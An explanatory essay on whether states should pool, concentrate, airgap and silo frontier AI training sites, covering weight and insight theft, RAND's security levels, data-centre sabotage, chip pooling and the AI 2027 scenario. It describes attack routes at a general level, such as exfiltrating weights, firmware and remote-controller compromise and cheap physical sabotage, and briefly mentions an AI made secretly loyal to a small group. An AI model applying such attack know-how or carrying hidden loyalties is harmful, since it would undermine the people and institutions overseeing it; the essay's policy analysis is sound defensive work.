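# Concentrated and Airgapped AI Training Sites in Competition Between States

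## What it means to concentrate and seal off AI computing

Advanced AI models are trained in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. Training a single model takes weeks or months. Private companies own most of these buildings today, and they spread them over many regions and connect them to the internet because customers and researchers use them remotely. A state that regards the resulting models as a matter of national security may instead want to gather the chips in a few guarded sites, disconnect those sites from outside networks and limit what any one researcher knows. Whether it should do so is disputed on engineering as well as strategic grounds.

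### The sites

Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates the size of AI infrastructure from satellite images and permits. It counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. The buildings need not share a network. The chips are graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, or custom designs, such as Google's TPUs.

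A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model (one at the edge of what AI can currently do), so developers split the calculation across many thousands of chips, which continually exchange results over very fast links inside the site. Operators usually guard a data centre by monitoring the data that crosses its boundary, but this misses the enormous volume that moves between chips inside a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of the security standards in common use, warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with that volume.

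The chips turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is so large that Epoch AI can often infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. The institute ranks sites by "IT power", the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other overheads add to these figures. At Epoch's default ratio for Amazon, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW in all.

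The order of those three is uncertain. Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The overall scale is not in doubt, and some plans go well beyond it. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction goes as planned.

The record computing capacity for a single AI site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same output) in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

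Even so, most of the world's AI chips are outside the data centers that Epoch tracks. Epoch's notes to *Largest AI Data Center* estimate that all the sites in its database together held 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A state that wanted most of its AI-relevant compute in one or two places would be reversing the present pattern.

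Technicians and guards work at the site, but the researchers who design the training runs mostly work in offices elsewhere and reach the chips over a network. An airgap would cut that connection, among others.

### What a rival could take or break

Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies this file can run the model if they also have its architecture (its structure before training begins), which they may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights deserve more protection than anything else in the building because they are the end product of all the chips, data and know-how that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind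 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These figures are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

Weights are at least bulky. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Most people who work with a model need its answers and not the file, so a company can keep the file on a few servers behind software that releases answers but doesn't allow the file to be copied. However, the speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expected this to become less common. Training also creates more copies. Operators save the partly trained model at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that each of these "checkpoints" is a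 portable copy of the model.

Algorithmic insights are methods that make training cheaper or models better, such as a change of architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a technique for the last stage of training. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because an architecture is much harder to keep secret, since it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and because many more people need to know it.

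Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, put numbers on the contrast. They are a forecaster's assumptions and not measurements. A thief after the weights has to move about 2 terabytes in a month; a thief after the month's best secrets does well with 1 kilobyte, and about 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. (Dean calls this a difference of around a million times. On his own figures it is two billion.)

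Sending out two terabytes in a month takes a continuous rate of nearly 0.8 megabytes per second. A defender can cap an outgoing line below that rate. RAND lists hardware limits on output among the measures for its higher security levels, although the experts it consulted disagreed strongly about whether such limits work without crippling legitimate use. A cap on a data line can't stop someone from memorizing a kilobyte, which is about one long paragraph of text.

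A rival can use stolen weights at once, with no further research, but they are only one model and will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen insight can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, provided it has the chips and engineers to use it. A well-equipped rival state has both, so a plan that protects only the weights leaves a good deal exposed.

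Training data matters less here. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so RAND considers it less exclusive to them.

A rival that only wants to cause delay can sabotage a training run without copying anything. It can corrupt the data or checkpoints, so that the finished model is worse than its makers think, or attack the equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation points to firmware, the low-level software inside chips and network cards, and to the controllers that operators use to restart and update servers remotely. A break-in there can spread through a whole cluster. Lost computing time is expensive, which makes it harder to decide whether to stop and investigate. A site that needs as much electricity as a city is also vulnerable to cyberattacks or bombings that interrupt its power supply.

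### Four separate measures

Talk of a sealed national AI project runs together four decisions that a government could take one at a time.

- Pooling puts chips under one project, so that a single management decides what they train.
- Placing them at one site is a decision about geography, whoever owns them.
- An airgap removes every network connection between a computer system and the outside world, so that data crosses only by a controlled transfer, such as a disk that a guard inspects.
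- Siloing, or compartmentalization, divides information so that each person or team knows only what their own work needs.

The government of a country with five AI companies and ten data centres could merge the companies' chips into one project while leaving all ten data centres in place and online, with staff free to talk about their work. It could make the five companies move into one industrial park and continue competing there, each with its own halls and internet line. It could leave ownership and location unchanged and order every company to disconnect its training clusters from the internet. Or it could leave the machines as they are and forbid researchers to discuss their work across teams.

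The phrase "compute concentration" can mean pooling computing power or placing it at one site, and it helps to know which a writer means, because either can happen without the other. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and one data centre can run many jobs for several customers in parallel. One company can also run its research on chips in several regions.

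Each measure also protects against something different. An airgap makes it far harder to steal the weights remotely, but it doesn't stop researchers from leaking what they know. Siloing reduces that risk by limiting what each researcher knows, though it doesn't stop an intruder on the network. Pooling offers no protection by itself and may give more people access. Placing the chips at one site leaves fewer perimeters to guard but increases the loss if that site is breached. None of the four measures stops a missile. That requires physical hardening, such as thicker walls or air defence, which is a separate decision.

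The measures still tend to go together, partly because one site is easier to cut off than ten. A training run that spans several sites needs long cables between them, which must be guarded. Dean's scenario relies on this. China merges its AI companies into one effort from about mid-2026 and centres it on a single zone by mid-2027, while American data centres stay far more spread out. Dean gives this as one reason why China reaches the highest level of protection for its weights a few months before the United States. The scenario is a forecast from April 2025, not evidence that the approach would work, but its reasoning is typical of people who favour concentration.

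Unlike the other three, an airgap limits how a company can sell access to its model. Companies earn money from a model by letting customers use it over the internet, and RAND notes that this need for constant availability restricts how far anyone can isolate it. An airgapped model can do research, including on its own successors, and can serve people on site. If its owner sells access to the public, however, some copy of the weights has to run on a machine with an outside connection.

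### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It then assessed which class of attacker could carry out each one. From this it built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a system needs against one class of attacker. The limits on team, time and budget below apply to a single operation and come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

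| Level | Attacker it should stop | Team | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable states | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
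| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit the table well. A disgruntled senior researcher has almost no budget and no team, but RAND places him at SL3 because he already has access, so a system at SL2 isn't designed to stop him.

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most for competition between states. SL5 assumes an attack with a hundred times the budget and ten times the team. The top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. Anyone who thinks advanced AI will decide the balance of power has to assume that it is one of those targets, while those who see it as one valuable industry among several might settle for SL4, which costs much less.

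At SL3, RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and using two independent layers of security. At SL4, it recommends four layers and not relying on software alone at critical points. SL5, the highest level, calls for eight layers and protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence material. It is also the only level that calls for a full airgap, with weights kept on a completely isolated network except where the model is in production use.

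RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, and a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists. Both documents treat SL5 as a goal. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what SL5 would require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

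RAND's scale covers theft but not sabotage, so a site at SL5 could still lose its power supply to a bomb. The original levels also cover only the protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since made a parallel scale for insights, and a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

### Where the views divide

People who accept most of this still recommend opposite policies. Some hold that a state should gather its chips in a few hardened, isolated sites before a rival steals or destroys what they produce. Others hold that dispersed companies with open networks and researchers who share ideas freely will advance faster than any sealed project, and that this lead matters more than the security isolation provides. Still others hold that a sealed national project would alarm rivals and provoke theft, sabotage or a faster race, so a state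 is safer without one.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Can anyone secure a training site against a leading state's top-priority effort? How much does isolation slow research? Is one large site easier to destroy than many smaller ones? Would rivals who saw such a site going up copy it, attack it, or offer to negotiate?

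## The case for concentrating and hardening

People who want a state to concentrate and seal off its AI computing expect AI to match people at every kind of intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) within a few years, and to far surpass that level (superintelligence) soon afterwards. They also expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a military advantage that no rival can counter. If they are right, model weights will become a country's most valuable secret, and a technology company is the wrong body to guard them.

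In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for fully airgapped data centres with the physical security of the most secure military bases. Researchers would work inside SCIFs (rooms that meet US standards for the most sensitive intelligence), and labs would rigidly silo information. He wanted data centres that run finished models to be protected as heavily as those that train them.

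The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up part of the idea that November. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members approved the report, which proposes multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", which would move AI supplies to the front of manufacturers' queues. The recommendation does not mention airgaps, guarded sites or pooled chips, so it supports a national effort but no particular layout. A year later, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed that American firms rent the most advanced chips to Chinese users through the cloud instead of selling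 them. The commission put a further recommendation on technology competition with China in a classified annex.

The operational detail comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the American firm Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading AI companies. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they redacted parts of the text.

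Together, these writers make three arguments, which apply to different countries. Protection against theft matters most to the leading country, which has the most to lose. Protection against sabotage matters to any country whose project looks close to success. Pooling chips helps most where they are scarce, which currently means China.

### What theft costs a leader

Aschenbrenner thinks that American companies would be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret. He estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about three. A Chinese company without two to four years of these improvements would therefore need a cluster 10 to 100 times as large to keep up. He thinks that US export controls on Nvidia chips raise Chinese costs perhaps threefold, and that Washington is protecting this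 smaller advantage while failing to protect the larger one.

Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes.

Aschenbrenner also worries about stolen weights, but mostly those of future models. In 2024 he thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research itself. A thief could set many copies of it to work on a better model, which would speed up the research again, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he writes. He also wants the lead as a safety margin, because a lead of one or two years, unlike one of a month or two, would let a country pause for six months to make sure its systems are under control.

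He doubts that companies can provide this security alone. One security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Harris and Harris add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies do, so Chinese officials may know more about an American company's progress than American officials do. They write that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," and would therefore secure the research before accelerating it.

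Aschenbrenner argues that even if security slows research, a country is better off working at 90% speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and losing them. No company will accept the slowdown alone, because its domestic competitors would overtake it, so the government has to impose it on all of them.

His percentages are illustrative, and they assume that an unprotected company loses everything at once. For a less extreme case, suppose the leader advances ten steps a year and a rival working alone advances five, so that without theft the lead grows by five steps a year. Security that stops all theft but slows the leader by 10% reduces that gain to four steps, which is worthwhile if theft would otherwise wipe out more than a fifth of the five-step gain. If the same security slows the leader by 40%, the lead grows by only one step a year, and theft would have to wipe out more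 than four-fifths of the five-step gain to justify the security. The argument therefore gets stronger as theft wipes out more of the gain and as security slows the leader less.

There is good evidence that Chinese operations reach American technology companies. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes app and exporting it as PDF files. Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data in the cloud. The evidence that rivals have already taken frontier weights or most of the important methods is weaker. For this claim, Harris and Harris rely on unnamed insiders, who told them that weights are regularly stolen, and on former officials, who judge that China has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading companies. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

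In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but it is still hard to tell whether he was right, because a rival that uses the same method may have stolen it or developed it independently.

The Chinese company DeepSeek complicates Aschenbrenner's argument. Harris and Harris credit three fairly simple techniques in its V3 model with improving its computing efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published them. If Chinese researchers find such techniques on their own, perfect American security would protect a smaller lead than he supposes. Supporters of a national project also disagree about the size of the lead. The commission called the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying from one to the next, according to The Decoder's *US Congress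 pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

Aschenbrenner gives two examples of secrecy that worked. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong the next year and had no published figure to check it against, so his error helped steer the German bomb project towards heavy water. The second example is trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Both examples support discretion and siloing, but neither Fermi nor the trading firms needed an airgap or a single guarded site.

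A country that gains an extra year by protecting its AI training from other states will get less than a year's worth of safety work out of it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such protection would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else.

### How sabotage could stall a project

In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited a working AI data centre, which had cost about $2 billion, with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel. One operator estimated that he could destroy a key part of such a facility for less than $20,000. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Many of the parts an attacker could hit are on back-order for years, and some come only from China.

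A rival can also combine sabotage with theft. A country in a race can't wait a year to repair a damaged site, so it has to move the work to a less secure data centre, where the weights are easier to steal. Several of the security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed expect a rival to wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, then copy what it needs, quietly disrupt the company's work, and finish first.

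An airgap gives little protection against equipment that arrives already tampered with. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that an attacker could use as a way in. They also worry about the controllers used to manage servers remotely, because one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them. They want the United States to make as many of these parts as it can at home, which they admit would take years.

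They prefer one site because the cables between sites are vulnerable. Intelligence specialists told them that links between campuses in different states would be too easy to attack, even over dedicated fibre. This argument is weaker than it looks. Later in the same study they accept that a project may have to spread out, and ask for continuous monitoring of the fibre. Encryption could protect the traffic, but they suspect that someone has broken, or soon will break, RSA, a widely used method for exchanging secret keys, though they say they have no private information about this. Even if they are right, someone who owns both ends of a cable can send the keys by courier instead of using RSA.

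Harris and Harris want to make attacks difficult enough that the attacker can't stay hidden, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. They don't expect the defenses to be perfect. They would also pair the project from the start with operations to disrupt Chinese AI, because they think a defended site is not enough. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply to his essays, objects that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. Harris and Harris answer that China would respond anyway to a private company on the verge of superintelligence.

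Their cost estimate for an attack comes from a single visit, and the redactions hide the method. If accurate, it supports hardening more than concentration. They put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars, which the owner of an existing data centre could pay now. The case for a new building rests on the separate threat of equipment that reads a computer's activity from the signals it gives off. Protecting against that requires setting the servers well back from the walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Several teams were studying whether an existing data centre could meet this standard, and their preliminary answer was no.

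### Pooling scarce chips

A country short of chips has another reason to concentrate them, unrelated to security. Its companies may together own enough chips for a very large training run, even though no single company does.

If a country has 1.5 million H100-equivalents split equally among five firms, no firm can use more than 0.3 million in a training run. Pooling the chips under the government would allow a run that uses all 1.5 million, five times as many. At Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest site, a fivefold increase takes about 16 months.

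Part of the gain disappears if the firms own different chips. Chips in a training run depend on each other's results, so the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Suppose that three of the firms together own 0.9 million chips as fast as an H100, and the other two together own 1.2 million chips that are half as fast, equivalent to 0.6 million H100s. If engineers give all 2.1 million chips equal shares of the work, every chip runs at the pace of the slowest, and the pool performs like 1.05 million H100s, or 3.5 times what one firm has. If the software for mixed chips wastes another fifth (a figure chosen only for illustration), the pool performs like 0.84 million H100s, or 2.8 times what one firm has.

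This is less than the 0.9 million that the three firms with fast chips could have used by themselves. Engineers can recover some of the loss by giving slower chips smaller shares of the work, though this complicates the code. Or they can keep the slow chips out of the large training run and use them to test ideas, produce training data and run finished models.

Pooling adds no chips, so the country does one large training run instead of five smaller ones and gives up four chances to try something different. The gain is also smaller if one firm already owns a large share of the chips. If it owns half, pooling can at most double the largest run. Unless the firms' chips are already at one site, the large run also depends on fast cables between sites.

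A leading state could also gain by pooling its chips, but it has less need to, since its largest company may already have more chips than the rival's whole pool. It may also find pooling harder. Harris and Harris judge that China's government can concentrate hardware and industry behind a project more easily than the American government can. They expected the large American cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, so Washington could hardly afford to buy their participation. They suggest giving the companies' investors a share of the project's profits instead.

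### The Chinese zone in *AI 2027*

The fullest account of how a follower might do all this is a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which describes AI development month by month. It draws on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises. According to a statement in the online edition, the scenario is an attempt to predict events, not to recommend them. The leading American company in the story is called "OpenBrain" and its Chinese counterpart is called "DeepCent".

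By the middle of 2026 in the story, China has 3 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Half of China's compute is less than a year old and comes from 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s, 2 million Huawei chips and about 1 million weaker chips that China imported legally. In the scenario, a GB300 is equivalent to 7.5 H100s, a Huawei chip to 0.4 and one of the legal imports to 0.25. The strongest new chip is 30 times as powerful as the weakest, a far worse mismatch than in the example of the five firms.

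China's leader then decides to nationalize AI research. The companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share model weights and divide up the work. One campus might train a new model while another generates data for it and a third runs experiments. Over a year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent, which can soon use almost 50% of the country's AI-relevant compute. The rest is scattered among small clusters or used for ordinary work such as recommending videos.

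The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing that the researchers will eventually move into. It sends the zone over 80% of China's new chips. Using new chips avoids having to move old ones, but takes time. The zone has enough power for the largest centralized cluster in the world at least a year before it has enough chips to use that power.

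In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent in return. By then China's Centralized Development Zone holds 40% of the country's AI-relevant compute, or 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. DeepCent has airgapped the zone and siloed the staff, and the attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage".

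(The 40% looks a little high. If China's stock grows from 3 million in mid-2026 to the 5 million that this share implies, then 80 to 90% of the new chips comes to between 1.6 and 1.8 million, or roughly a third of the total. The authors seem to have counted chips from early 2026, before the zone existed.)

OpenBrain can't seal itself off in the same way. Its computing is spread over campuses across the United States, connected by billions of dollars' worth of fibre. Some data centres run copies of the model to produce training data, others use the data to update the weights, and the new weights have to reach all of them every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why OpenBrain rejects the simplest robust defence, closing every fast connection out of the data centres. Connections slow enough to hinder theft would also be too slow for the company's own training. If it took a month to send 2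 terabytes, each daily update would take a month to arrive. Instead, the company cuts most of its outside connections, keeps the links between its training sites, and adds monitoring and another layer of encryption.

The best engineering argument for a single site is that the data transfers needed for training stay inside the zone, so DeepCent can have both an airgap and fast training.

The attacks on the zone fail only because the story was written that way, though. Aschenbrenner's own list of what states have achieved includes breaking into an airgapped atomic weapons programme. The 2-gigawatt scale is also ambitious, at nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the largest real site in November 2026.

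The zone also doesn't bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain, which still has twice as much compute. The other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent, so a pooled American project would have 3.5 times OpenBrain's compute. DeepCent's chips need more complicated training code, which runs more slowly and fails more often, and most of them can't use CUDA, the Nvidia software on which much AI code depends. AI 2027 gives no figure for the lost efficiency, but it assumes that the stolen Agent-2 could recover most of it within a month or so. In the story, China catches up through theft as much as through concentration, and its zone protects a model that it took from an undefended rival.

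### If AI progress is slower

All three arguments depend on a short timetable. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected early on that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in its forecasts, but that the median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* also estimates that the decisive stretch of its story, in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

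In a long contest, a stolen model would be worth less because it would be out of date long before it could do research on its own successors. Stolen methods would keep more of their value, so siloing would matter more relative to airgaps. Losing six months of work would be a serious setback in a two-year race but tolerable in a ten-year one. Pooling chips would still allow a bigger training run, but a country short of chips would have time to make more, so the case for merging its companies would weaken each year.

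Aschenbrenner would still start tightening security early, because he thinks a sudden clampdown on the eve of superintelligence would hurt research far more than a gradual one. One security expert told Harris and Harris that even RAND's SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years to implement. If a government had a decade, it could add such requirements to each new generation of data centres and avoid a crash programme.

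Harris and Harris also argue that the money would not be wasted even if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. People would still want to use AI, and bigger data centres with more power could serve them more cheaply, much as fibre left over from the dot-com bust later carried internet traffic. That holds for the buildings, chips and power stations, but the owner would have to remove the airgap before selling access to the public.

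## The case for staying dispersed and fast

People who oppose a sealed national project think a country leads in AI because several well-funded companies compete, pick up one another's ideas and sell what they build. A government that merged those companies and disconnected them from outside networks would lose most of the competition, much of the exchange of ideas and nearly all of the private money. Opponents accept that a dispersed industry leaks, but they think a leading country that moves fast can stay ahead despite some leaks, while slowing down would lose it the lead even if it kept every secret.

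### One western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several and concludes that merging western AGI development is "probably net bad", though with great uncertainty. It uses "a single project" to mean pooled control, so its arguments do not settle whether the sites should be airgapped.

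Merging companies that race one another would remove much of their incentive to skimp on safety, but Forethought expects the benefit to be modest. Teams inside one project can race too, and a government could regulate several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

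Pooling American chips in one project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A long lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing from human level to superintelligence. But a single large project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the country can pause, but Forethought points out that a government may find it harder to pause a project it created to beat China.

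Concentration of power is the deciding consideration for Forethought. If one project has the only advanced systems, a small group inside it could use them to seize control of the country. They might also make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose this. A project without competitors would also have no need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

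A government could write safeguards into the project, such as a rule letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought replies that a powerful project could later get such rules changed, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

Power might concentrate anyway if one company used AI to do its research and pulled far ahead. One of Forethought's remedies is to make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. That would put powerful models on more computers that a foreign state could attack, which would weaken the security that supporters of hardening want. Forethought's verdict also depends on how it ranks the dangers, since it puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10% and says that someone who puts it much higher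 might reasonably prefer one project.

Forethought concedes that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and the government's help. But it would also be a more attractive target, so rivals would try harder to break in and might start before the defences were ready. A project larger than the companies it replaced would also have more staff and buildings through which to get in. Forethought can't say which effect is stronger, and adds that a government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

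Whether merging AI companies reduces the risk of theft depends partly on whose models are worth stealing. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three companies. If the chances are independent, it has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose that the companies merge, and that better security halves the 20% but the rival's greater effort then triples it, to 30%. The merger lowers the risk from 49% to 30% if the rival would have been content with any company's model, but raises it from 20% to 30% if only the leading company's model was worth stealing.

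In early 2026 the American companies' best models were close in capability. Those that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April all scored between about 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A thief would have done well with any of them, which favours merging. But the three chances are unlikely to be independent, since a method that works on one company may work on the others, and this brings the 49% down.

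### Who pays for the chips

Companies resist isolation because a model earns money only where customers can reach it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and attributes that revenue's growth to coding and to longer tasks that models do on their own. For this work, customers connect the model to their own files and software, often for hours.

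Revenue from released models helps pay for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives research costs as the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit. Investors cover the shortfall. They can't easily judge a model that nobody outside the company can use, so they look at releases and at what customers pay for them. A company that released nothing for two years would need a great deal of trust from its investors.

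High costs don't necessarily force companies to merge. Forethought argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the customers and both cover their costs.

The counterargument is that revenue matters less once laboratories use AI mainly for their own research. A chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, a company may gain more by using its chips for that work than by renting the model out, and an airgap would then cost it few sales. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from such research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

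Washington would struggle to replace what the big cloud companies spend on chips. The reply is therefore strongest for a short final stretch, after private money has built the data centres. It is weaker for the years of building beforehand, which is when Aschenbrenner wants security to start tightening. If the government waits for the final stretch, it keeps the revenue but may not have time to secure anything.

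### Why a country that is behind publishes

Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. Even if weights are a country's most valuable secret, a country in second place has less to hide, because the leader already has a better model and learns little from a weaker one. Publishing also lets the follower's own companies learn a lot from each other.

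Chinese developers told aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with their own final stages of training. This gives China part of what it would gain by pooling its chips, because five companies can start from one published model instead of each training their own, and no government has had to merge them. The savings extend to Chinese provinces, which could never each afford to train a frontier model but can build local applications on a free one, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) note in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*.

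Open weights have won China users abroad whom it might not otherwise have reached. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Chinese companies give up revenue by publishing their weights, but they also put pressure on their competitors' revenue, which pays for the leader's chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper models that customers can run on their own machines.

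If this explanation is right, we would expect China to publish less as it catches up. Singer and Sheehan found that pattern in Chinese AI policy since 2017, with leaders loosening rules when they felt behind and tightening them when they felt strong. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, some of its staff reportedly had to surrender their passports.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights and core methods of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026),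 the rules would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers) or ranked among the world's top ten. By then, four released Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold, but none had reached the training threshold.

Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its new flagship Qwen in November without releasing the weights. They describe a government worried about both hacking and its technological position, so the change only partly supports the explanation.

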